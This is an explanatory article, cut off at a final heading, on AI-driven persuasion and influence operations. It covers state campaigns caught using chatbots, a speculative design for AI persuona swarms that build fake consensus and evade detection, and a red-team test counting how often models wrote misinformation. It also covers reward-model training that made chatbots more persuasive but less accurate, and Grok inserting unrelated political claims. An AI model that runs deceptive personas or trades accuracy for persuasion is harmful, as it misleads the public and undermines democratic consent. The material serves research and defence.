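# AI persuasion at scale: elections, protests, false alarms and artificial companions

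## What is AI persuasion at scale, and what is it feared to do?

AI persuasion at scale means using artificial intelligence to change what very large numbers of people believe or do, either by talking with each of them separately or by posting under many invented identities at once. It relies on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn the patterns of language from an enormous amount of text and can then write, answer questions and hold a conversation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are built on these models. The fear is that somebody could use them to destabilise a society by setting off a mass flight with false warnings, bringing crowds onto the streets or changing the result of an election. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) counts persuasive AI among the classic AI risk scenarios and asks why there is so little sign of it outside experiments,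 even though chatbots have changed people's minds in so many of them.

### What makes a language model usable for persuasion

Leaflets and television advertisements give everybody the same message and cannot respond to objections. Canvassers can respond, but they have to be paid and can visit only one household at a time. LLMs remove much of this trade-off between reach and responsiveness because they produce coherent arguments, reply immediately and adapt to what the other person has just typed. For this reason, *Can AI persuade us?* by Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan describes persuasion as moving from fixed messages to a continuing exchange.

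AI persuasion is also cheap. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) recruited people through advertisements to talk politics with a chatbot and paid about five cents in computing costs per conversation. At that price, a million conversations would cost $50,000, less than many campaign workers earn in a year, though finding a million willing people would cost much more. The conversations don't need to be long. In one of the team's survey experiments, the median participant typed about 98 words and the chatbot about 258.

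The low cost of AI persuasion matters because its arguments are good. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that chatbots were more persuasive in conversation than professional canvassers and championship debaters.

The same model can also do routine campaign work. Scala (2026), in *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation*, lists translation, adapting a message to local audiences, simulating ordinary users and trying out different framings, and argues that AI "changes" the "economics" of propaganda rather than inventing it. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, emphasises volume, arguing that a political actor can shape attitudes by producing large amounts of plausible, authoritative-sounding text, without any psychological profile of the reader. None of these abilities is harmful in itself, and Hinds and colleagues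 point out that conversations with AI can also reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

### Who might use it

States are the best-documented users of AI persuasion. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a group of accounts that used ChatGPT to promote the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Investigators checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The posts drew few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers a network of likely Chinese origin that campaigned against new data centres in the United States. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence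 campaigns. Such operators typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and some use several models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026).

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) names domestic political elites and parties as major drivers of disinformation, although foreign governments get most of the attention, perhaps too much. Companies also sell disinformation as a service. A podcast from Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, discusses documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy that describe a "Smart Propaganda System", which collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas (invented online identities). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists politically motivated individuals, along with state propaganda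 institutions and ordinary criminals, among those the company had stopped from misusing Claude.

AI companies are a special case because they already have an audience, which other persuaders must find. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, use the episode to illustrate the common worry that a company could alter its chatbot's instructions or training to steer what millions of users believe. People noticed Grok's crude insertions, but a slight preference for some sources over others would be harder to spot.

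### Persuasion, mobilisation and deception

Persuasion changes what someone believes or prefers, while mobilisation gets people who already agree to act. If a woman who has favoured a higher minimum wage for ten years joins her first march, her behaviour has changed but her opinion has not, so an experiment that measures only opinions would miss the change.

A rumour is an unverified claim that passes from person to person, whether or not anyone planted it, and it may turn out to be true. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose. The definition includes misleading content because, as Scala observes, many operations use authentic material, such as a real document with half its context missing or a minor official error exaggerated into a scandal. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually concealed effort to change what a population believes or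 does. These categories overlap in practice. An operation may invent a story, which is disinformation, and thousands of people who sincerely believe it may then pass it on as a rumour.

Legitimate campaigning ends where persuasion becomes manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, says persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding, and acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to recognise it. Part of the difficulty is that the word covers two separate faults, hiding who is speaking and arguing dishonestly. Either can occur without the other, as when a party lies under its own name or a fake neighbour cites accurate statistics.

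A party campaigns openly when its chatbot carries the party's name and defends its programme. If the party posts the same sentences under the names of five hundred invented residents, it creates a synthetic consensus, the false appearance that many independent people agree. Readers then can't discount the messages as coming from the party, because they don't know the source. An AI swarm would do this with many AI-run personas that coordinate and adapt.

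But concealment does not necessarily make an individual argument more persuasive. Chen and colleagues had their chatbot tell some participants it was human and others that it was an AI, and found no difference in how much opinions changed. Real grassroots movements can also look coordinated from outside. Scala therefore wants analysts to consider innocent explanations before they treat a burst of similar messages as an attack, since a government that assumes every hostile crowd has been manipulated will end up policing dissent.

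### Flight, protest and elections

Mass flight, protests and changed election results tend to appear together in warnings about AI, but they depend on people doing quite different things.

A false warning of a flood, a chemical leak or an approaching army can make a population flee without changing anyone's convictions. It needs only quick compliance for a few hours. People need not even fully believe it. Someone who gives it one chance in ten of being true may sensibly leave anyway, if leaving takes only an afternoon and staying might be fatal. Speed and an apparently trustworthy source matter most, and the deception has to last only until a more trusted source denies it. Patient argument, which chatbots have proved best at, contributes little. Flight destabilises through its physical effects, such as blocked roads, injuries in the rush, and police and ambulances tied up in the wrong place.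 It can also do slower damage if people ignore the next warning, which may be real.

Protests depend on action by people who already agree with the cause. In a country of 50 million, a crowd of 100,000 is 0.2% of the population, and what everyone else thinks hardly matters on the day. Sympathisers who stay home usually do not know when and where to go, doubt that others will come, or fear the consequences. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that AI agents could work at the edges of social networks, where early mobilisation often begins, though they present this as a projection, not an observation. Large protests are an ordinary part of democratic life. They count as destabilising only when deception helps to produce violence, for instance by sending two hostile groups to the same square, or when the unrest leaves a government unable to function or gives it a pretext for emergency powers.

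Changing an election result takes small shifts of opinion across many voters, and those shifts must last until polling day despite the other side's campaigning. Suppose 10 million people vote and the leading candidate is ahead by one percentage point, or 100,000 votes. Each voter who switches from the leader to the runner-up narrows the margin by two votes, so just over 50,000 switches, or about one voter in 200, would reverse the result. If the leader's supporters stayed home instead, it would take twice as many of them, because each would narrow the margin by only one vote.

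AI persuasion would damage consent in an election if it helped a candidate win through deception or led a large part of the public to stop accepting results at all. Schroeder and colleagues particularly fear the second outcome. They argue that steadily growing doubt about electoral commissions and courts could make it acceptable to postpone a vote or reject a certified result. An operation that spread such doubt could succeed without changing any ballots.

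Evidence about one of these dangers is therefore of limited use in judging the others. An experiment in which a chatbot shifts people's views on taxation is relevant to elections, but it is weak evidence about protests and almost none about whether a family would flee its home because of a false alarm.

### Exposure and acceptance

A message has to reach someone before it can move them. Chen and colleagues take this two-step account from the political scientist John Zaller, who wrote in 1992 that people must first receive a message and can only then accept it. As a rough formula:

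people changed = people targeted × share exposed × share of those exposed who change

The team's own recruitment figures show how much exposure matters. Their advertisement on Meta's platforms, which offered people a dollar to talk with their chatbot, reached 8,253 users. Of these, 73 wrote at least two messages to the bot, an exposure rate of 0.9%. To estimate acceptance, the team used an earlier survey experiment in which both a chatbot and a video had raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points immediately afterwards and about 5 points a month later. Using the one-month figure, the advertisement would change the minds of fewer than four of the people it reached (5% of 73 is 3.65).

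Doubling either rate doubles the result, but exposure has far more room to grow. If everyone who saw the advertisement had talked to the bot, it would have persuaded about 413 people. At the observed rates, an advertisement shown to 130 million American adults would produce roughly 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, on the generous assumption that people who click on an advertisement are as persuadable as people who take surveys for money.

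Ordinary video advertising, by contrast, reaches people easily but persuades few of them. Chen and colleagues estimate that a month of YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip would reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes, at $100 per vote against $48 to $74 for the chatbot. The comparison is somewhat suspect, because the team asked twelve experts how much of a survey effect survives in real life, then applied the lowest answer, 1%, to the advertisements and 100% to the chatbot. With the experts' median answer of 14%, the advertisements would win about 294,000 votes at around $7 each, and the chatbot would no longer be cheaper.

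Simon makes the same point, arguing that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that putting content in front of people often costs more than generating it. Even an AI company, whose users come to it on their own, has to wait for the right subject to come up. Velez and colleagues instructed a chatbot to argue about universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, but after eight weeks 40% of its users had not encountered the topic. A false warning may reach people more easily, because frightened people forward it to one another.

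### How to read the size of an effect

Persuasion experiments usually compare people who talked with a persuasive chatbot against a control group that did not, and report the difference in one of several units.

The simplest measure is points on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). Simon describes a study of more than 42,000 participants, by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, in which conversations moved opinions by about 10 points on average. A shift of that size takes someone from mildly opposed to lukewarm.

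Percentage points are the difference between two percentages, so support that rises from 40% to 43% has risen by three percentage points. Support changes only when people cross the midpoint of the scale, but the average can move without anyone crossing it. If everyone in a room moved from 30 to 40 on the scale, the average would rise by ten points and no one would have changed sides. If everyone moved from 45 to 55, the average would rise by the same amount, but support would go from 0% to 100%.

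The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely answers are spread, and researchers use it to compare studies whose questions used different scales. An effect of 0.36 SD means the average answer moved by about a third of that spread.

One result from Velez and colleagues can be expressed in all of these units. A single openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. That is about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, where each of the four steps is worth 25. When the team treated one of the questions as a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shift was 21 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 16.9 to 24.9. This last figure sounds the most dramatic, partly because the team counted neutral answers as votes against, so a small move from "neutral" to "somewhat agree" counted as a whole vote gained.

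Percentages given without the word "points" often cause confusion. Simon reports that conversations were about 41% to 52% more effective than single fixed messages, which is a ratio between two effects. If a conversation moves people by 10 points, the fixed message moves them by about 7, a difference of about three points. The date of measurement can matter just as much as the unit. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the effect fell from 13 points to 5 within about a month.

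## How does an AI-run campaign differ from older disinformation?

Before language models, anyone who wanted to run hundreds of fake accounts online had to hire staff to write the posts, in offices that became known as troll farms. Employees ran the accounts by hand, often copying the same text from one to another, and used bots, simple programs that follow a script, to repeat and like the results. Schroeder and colleagues, whose article on AI swarms appeared in *Science* in January 2026, describe the method as a mix of repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts meant to trigger the platforms' ranking algorithms. Wages made it expensive, and investigators could easily connect fifty accounts that posted the same sentence in the same minute.

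### The Internet Research Agency in 2016

The best-known troll farm is the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government. Its staff posed as Americans on social media during the 2016 presidential campaign and organised rallies from abroad. Facebook estimated that 126 million users could have seen Russian state-sponsored content over two years, and about 32 million Americans could have seen the agency's posts on Twitter over eight months.

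The Twitter estimate comes from *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), which linked survey answers from 1,496 American users to the posts that had appeared in their feeds. About 63% had at least one Russian post in their feed, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures and 10% for 98%. In the last month of the election campaign, an average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, alongside 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

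The team then compared each person's views in April 2016 with their views just before the election and with their vote. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinion, polarisation or vote. Because a small study can miss a real effect, they also calculated how large an effect their data could exclude. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion and polarisation, they could rule out effects above 0.2 standard deviations. For the vote, their best estimate was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a range from 1.15 points away to 0.78 points towards.

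Even the top of that range, a shift of 0.78 points among Twitter users, would probably have been too small to change the result in Wisconsin, which Trump won by 0.77 points. Only 21% of American adults used Twitter. If they made up the same share of voters, the shift would come to about 0.16 points of the whole electorate. Each switched vote changes the margin by two, so the margin would move by 0.33 points, less than half of what Hillary Clinton needed there, and she needed other states too.

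The study is observational, covers only Twitter, and leaves out the hacking that accompanied the posts. Eady and colleagues also acknowledge that a foreign campaign can succeed through the domestic reaction it provokes, which a survey of individual readers would not detect. Their estimates depend heavily on the small group of partisan Republicans who saw most of the posts. They say the result could well have been different with another audience, and an AI swarm might find one.

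### How a swarm would work

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents, meaning programs that can plan and carry out tasks by themselves. The agents keep the same identities over time, pursue a common goal while varying their wording, adapt to the people they interact with, and work across several platforms with little human supervision.

AI agents can maintain lasting identities because each one stores what its persona has said, to whom, and what life it claims to lead. An invented nurse who mentioned her night shifts in March does not complain about office hours in June. Older fake accounts usually had thin backstories because employees had to remember every detail. Operators value believable personas. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes work reports in which a Chinese team planned accounts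 with convincing daily lives and had them interact with one another. People did that planning and used ChatGPT to help write it up.

In a swarm, a central system would set the overall message and check in with the agents periodically, while each agent chose its own wording and timing. One operator could then run thousands of personas. In the most conjectural part of the article, Schroeder and colleagues speculate that such groups might develop their own norms and division of labour and drift from what their operator intended.

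The agents would next look for groups to join. Software can map who follows whom and which subjects a group cares about. A persona can then post in the group's slang and win followers before it promotes anything. The troll farm's posts mostly reached committed partisans, whereas a swarm could in principle seek out undecided people.

Finally, the swarm would adjust its messages based on the responses. Marketers already do this with A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a message to similar audiences and keep the one that does better. Schroeder and colleagues imagine swarms running millions of small A/B tests and spreading the winning versions at machine speed. But these tests need many readers. If 1% of readers respond to a message, an operator needs about 43,000 views of each version to detect reliably, by the usual statistical standards, whether new wording raises that to 1.2%. Larger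 differences take fewer views, but tests on an account that gets 50 views per post would reveal almost nothing. Even with a large audience, the tests would measure what attracts replies and shares, which may not be what changes minds.

Several of these abilities already exist separately. Language models can write falsehoods that readers rate as more human-like than falsehoods written by people, and agents can hold memories and divide up tasks. A system that combines these abilities, runs for months inside real communities and improves as it goes is still a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026), which has the same lead author, found "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. It separates swarms from two simpler kinds of operation, people using AI to write content and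 centrally managed networks of fake personas. Most of the documented cases belong to one of those two groups.

### Why synthetic consensus works

People have good reason to treat agreement as evidence. If five neighbours who have not spoken to one another all report smoke, there is probably a fire.

Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and that people are twice as likely to make such a claim when it is true as when it is false. One report raises the probability to 18%, and five independent reports raise it to 78%. But if one operator runs all five accounts, their reports together deserve no more weight than a single report. If the operator would have posted the claim whether or not it was true, the reports deserve no weight, and the probability should stay at 10%. A reader who arrives at 78% has reasoned correctly except in assuming that the five accounts belonged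 to five different people.

Identical posts gave readers a chance to notice that a campaign was coordinated. A swarm of AI-run accounts could pose as a pensioner, a student and a shopkeeper who reach the same conclusion for different reasons, and could post it in groups that normally disagree. Schroeder and colleagues worry particularly about apparent agreement across political divides, since a view that both sides seem to share looks like common sense. Likes from other fake accounts would add to the impression. Once some real people start repeating the view, part of the consensus becomes genuine, and removing the fake accounts no longer undoes it.

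People also take apparent agreement as a sign of what others will approve of, separately from whether a claim is true. Someone who privately doubts a rumour about a local mosque may stop objecting to it if the whole group seems to believe it. For this reason, the Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* says synthetic consensus can influence beliefs and norms even when individual claims are contested. Fact-checking the rumour would only partly help, because the doubter would still think the rest of the group believed it.

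Ordinary botnets have simulated agreement for years, and nobody has yet shown how much better a swarm would do it. Schroeder and colleagues call these harms conditional and expect them mainly where platforms reward coordinated messages and engagement matters more than authenticity. They also point out that once people know fake crowds exist, they may dismiss real ones, and anyone can discredit an opponent by calling him a bot. Some operators might therefore want to be discovered.

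### What operators can already build

In *Beyond Spam Bots* (2026), published by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia tested whether eight language models would take part in this kind of work. They sent each model many adversarial requests and counted how often it broke the rules. For misinformation, Claude 4 Sonnet broke them in 5.75% of cases, GPT-5 in 17%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 71.25% and DeepSeek-R1 in 74.25%. The highest rate was 80%, for a freely downloadable model whose safety training had been deliberately removed.

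Newer models have replaced several of these, so the ranking is already dated. The stripped model matters more, because operators can keep using it on their own computers even if commercial chatbots get better at refusing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports, for example, that in October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

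The NATO test measured willingness to write misinformation, which is only a small part of running a campaign. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia also describe a complete system, in which separate agents find communities, create personas, write, post and evaluate the results. They illustrate it with a seven-day campaign of false health claims that reached more than 85,000 people and led 347 real users to repeat its points. They present this as proof of rapid behavioural impact. Even if these figures are accurate, only about 0.4% of the people reached repeated the claims. The example is better evidence of how the agents work together than of what they can achieve.

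Real operations have moved gradually in the same direction. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024) announced the search of 968 social media accounts that Russian actors had used for an "AI-enhanced" bot farm. Less than a year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) described a commercial operator who sold "influence-as-a-service" and used Claude to orchestrate more than a hundred bot accounts for several clients. Earlier operators had mostly used the model to write text. The documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe something closer to a swarm. They are good evidence of what the company wanted to build and sell, but little evidence of how well it works.

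*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times investigation from September 2026, describes the nearest thing to a working swarm. American officials, who spoke anonymously, and security researchers told the reporters that Iran, China and groups in Israel had released hundreds of agents built on Chinese open models. The agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok by themselves, filled them with false posts and coordinated the messaging. The campaigns were "crude", but agents handled every stage with very little human involvement, so the forecast is hard to dismiss as science fiction. This is still compatible with Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues' finding from the following month, because a few crude campaigns are not adaptive swarms operating at scale.

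### How much attention real operations get

OpenAI's reports give the most detailed public figures on engagement, most of them tiny. The user who wanted to attack Takaichi was also editing reports on a much larger programme of "cyber special operations", with 300 operators in one province and thousands of fake accounts. One unit counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments. In the Takaichi campaign, no video OpenAI found on one YouTube channel had more than four views, and the most popular cartoon on the art site Pixiv had 108.

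Another case in the same report comes close to a natural experiment. An account linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram, generated seven posts from a single prompt, and six of them appeared on X under different names. The most successful post got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views from an account with 827. Since the same model generated all the posts together, OpenAI concludes that follower numbers probably explain the difference better than the use of AI does.

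Operators with no following of their own sometimes reached an audience by getting articles into the press. This is an old technique, and although AI makes the articles cheaper to produce, an editor still has to accept them. OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity that stays on one platform and reaches no outside audience, to 6. A network that defended an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina had Facebook pages with a few hundred followers each, and its typical posts got fewer than ten reactions. It still reached the low end of category 4, because regional news outlets appear to have published some of its articles. A Russian operation in Africa got the same rating with 53 articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen, whose photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. Both were rated higher than the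 Rybar network, whose main Telegram channel had 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes two more operations, one Russian and one Iranian, that used fake journalists and a think tank.

The two Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's June 2026 report, one against American data centres and one against tariffs, stayed in category 1. The fake Israeli institute that OpenAI exposed in August reached the lower end of category 3. Large numbers of accounts can also be misleading. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that X identified 200,000 Chinese bot accounts in August 2026, of which only about 200 were posting against AI.

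These figures probably understate the activity. AI companies can report only the operations they catch using their models, and the most careful operators may run open models on their own machines. OpenAI's June report dealt with attacks on the company and its industry, so OpenAI had reason to exaggerate the threat. That makes its finding of little or no engagement more credible, if anything. Engagement measures only exposure, and DiResta treats the effect of these campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

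### The old model and the new one

| | Troll farms and simple bots | AI-run campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | Wages for every writer | Cents per conversation, plus the cost of accounts, advertising and reach |
| **Labour** | Staff write, schedule and reply | Agents can do all of this, but large state programmes still employ hundreds of people |
| **Variety of text** | Copied posts and templates | New wording for each persona and audience |
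| **Two-way conversation** | A few replies, written by hand | Replies to anyone at any hour; scammers already use this |
| **Language range** | Needs fluent speakers | Many languages, probably with weaker results where training data is scarce |
| **Ease of detection** | Repeated text and timing give accounts away | Harder from the text alone; the AI company may see the operation first |

AI saves a campaign less money than the low price of generated text suggests. The Rybar-linked user also asked ChatGPT to edit proposals for interference campaigns in Africa, and the most ambitious had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. Those plans included local agents and large events, which language models don't make cheaper.

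Two-way conversation is the biggest change, though the best evidence for it comes from crime. OpenAI's February report describes a romance scam, very probably run from Cambodia, that used social media advertisements to send Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human workers and further automation took over on Telegram. The scammers' own messages suggest they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, although OpenAI could not confirm this. A political operation could divide the work the same way, but it would still have to pay for the advertisements.

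AI-run campaigns still contain careless mistakes. An article on the fake Israeli institute's website referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", leaving the Russian word for "traffic light" untranslated. Other operators asked ChatGPT to avoid long dashes, which many readers see as a sign of AI writing, and removing them garbled the text on one Ghanaian website.

AI-run campaigns are harder to detect from their posts because the wording varies, so platforms have to look for coordinated behaviour instead of copied text. But an operator who uses a commercial chatbot reveals much of the plan to the chatbot's provider, which makes detection easier. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported on nine influence cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, some involving hundreds of accounts made to look like ordinary people. Anthropic said it may see an operation "while the operation is still being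 built", before any platform has a post to examine. Operators avoid this exposure when they switch to open models, as the Chinese programme had begun to do.

### Is attention the real limit?

The main objection to the swarm forecast is that propagandists were never short of text. Michigan Public (2024) quoted Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, who said that AI increased the volume of posts and improved translations but did not solve the main problem of getting them in front of people in a credible way. The 2016 data support this. 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the Russian content in people's feeds, so removing nearly all the others, or adding a thousand more like them, would have made little difference.

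Schroeder and colleagues argue that a swarm would build its own audience. They attribute part of the Internet Research Agency's weakness to the cost and slow pace of human work. Agents that never stop could spend months gaining followers, find the communities most likely to listen, and learn what the platforms' algorithms promote. The Twitter data offer some support for this. By election day, 75–80% of exposures came through retweets, mostly by ordinary accounts that people already followed. Posts that more people wanted to share would therefore have travelled further, and better writing could make people more willing to share them.

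Greater reach is therefore possible, but the evidence so far supports Nimmo. Operators have had capable language models for several years, and they still get most of their readers from popular accounts, advertisements and news websites. The models also make text easier to produce for everyone else who wants attention, including rival swarms, while the time people spend reading stays much the same. A swarm would have to win trust better than its competitors, and no published case shows one doing that.

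The objection is weaker against operations that do not need a large audience. Some networks write mainly for the programs that collect training data for chatbots, and hardly need human readers. Harassment needs only one reader, the target, who is likely to see every message. According to the Chinese programme's reports, operators spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian, and a 2023 Voice of America report confirms that such material circulated. The programme's reports also claim that operators provoked another dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were sent, but it found that Hui's account was restricted and that several impostors were using his name and picture. People did most of this work. Schroeder and colleagues expect that thousands of AI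 personas will be able to do the same while adapting to each reply, and such a campaign could drive a journalist or politician out of public life without persuading anyone else.

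## How far can a conversation with an AI change someone's opinion?

Persuasion experiments pay participants a small fee to talk with a chatbot. They therefore measure only whether people accept a message, and not whether it would get their attention, which political operators struggle to do. The largest set of these experiments appears in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which *Science* published in December 2025. Across three experiments, they collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models.

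### What nine minutes of conversation can do

Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. A model then argued for that position over two to ten turns, and the participants rated their agreement again. The team compared these final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average, although participants could have stopped after two turns and still been paid.

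The average version of the chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points. People who initially opposed the position moved by 15.2 points, partly because they had more room to move.

Reading an argument, without any conversation, produced much of this effect. A 200-word argument by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved readers by six to seven points, about three fewer than a conversation with the same models did. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but it was a much smaller study and could easily have missed a three-point difference.

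### Training matters more than size

Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models persuade better. Among models they had trained for conversation in the same way, ten times more computing power in the original training added about 1.8 points. If persuasiveness depended only on model size, the companies and states with the most computing power would have the best persuaders.

But differences in post-training, the training a model receives after its initial training, had a larger effect than scale. OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than the larger GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1). It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, though the two were about the same size. The team estimated that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points.

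The team then tried to make models more persuasive. They began by training open models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but this produced no measurable gain.

The second method, reward modelling, worked better. The team used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model to predict how much a reply would change the other person's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This raised the open models' effect from 7.3 points to about 9.6. With this method, a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the selection to make much difference.

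Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. A better prompt raised it by as much as 27%, shifting opinions by 10.6 points instead of 8.3. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. A small group could train a persuasive model from a free one such as Llama, which weakens any safety policy that monitors only the largest models.

### Why facts seem to work

Each chatbot received one of eight instructions on how to argue. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two techniques with a good reputation among human campaigners, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing defends a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing relies on sympathetic questions and personal experience.

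To find out why facts worked, the team counted the checkable claims in each conversation, such as "Rents rose by 8% last year", and called this measure information density. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions.

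Reward modelling can favour replies with many facts without anyone intending it. The reward model learns only which replies tend to precede a large change of opinion. If those replies are full of facts, it will usually select the drafts with the most facts at each turn. But reward modelling added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. At 0.3 points each, these would account for about a third of a point of the 2.3-point gain, so the reward model was probably also selecting better claims or better ways of presenting them.

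In a later experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation more directly by matching chatbots against champion debaters and slowing the AI down. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the team held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its 4.1-point lead over specially coached debaters disappeared. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them.

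This is good evidence that the AI's advantage comes from how much it can write. It is weaker evidence that the claims themselves persuade people, because the limit changed length, speed and number of claims together. If the claims do matter, each one might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the items on it, in which case padding would persuade them as effectively as evidence.

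Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave four newer models the same instruction to use facts and found no overall benefit. Claude, Gemini and Grok became slightly more persuasive, but GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. The models tested in 2025 strongly tended to be more persuasive when they gave more information, but this does not seem to hold for every model.

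### Why accuracy falls

Most of what the chatbots told people was true. In the *Science* study, an AI fact-checker with web search rated 81% of claims as more accurate than inaccurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But accuracy fell in many of the conditions that made models more persuasive. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor.

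Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive a chatbot would be if it combined the most effective model, prompt and training. It would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average condition. Each conversation would therefore contain about 16 accurate claims instead of five, but also nearly seven inaccurate ones instead of one.

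The evidence is mostly against the explanation that falsehoods persuade better. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than truth. Once the team allowed for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones did not predict persuasion. Telling one model to make up information also made it no more persuasive, but this test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

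More probably, the models make errors because they produce so many claims. Any issue has a limited supply of well-established facts, and a model that has to produce more will start using doubtful ones. The reward model's score didn't penalise mistakes, because it measured only the expected change of opinion. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy is not inevitable, though, since training on successful conversations made the open models 4.9 percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive.

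People in these conversations are poor at noticing false claims. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants were barely more likely to think their partner had lied when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Participants also felt just as well informed by false claims as by true ones.

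### Arguing for something false

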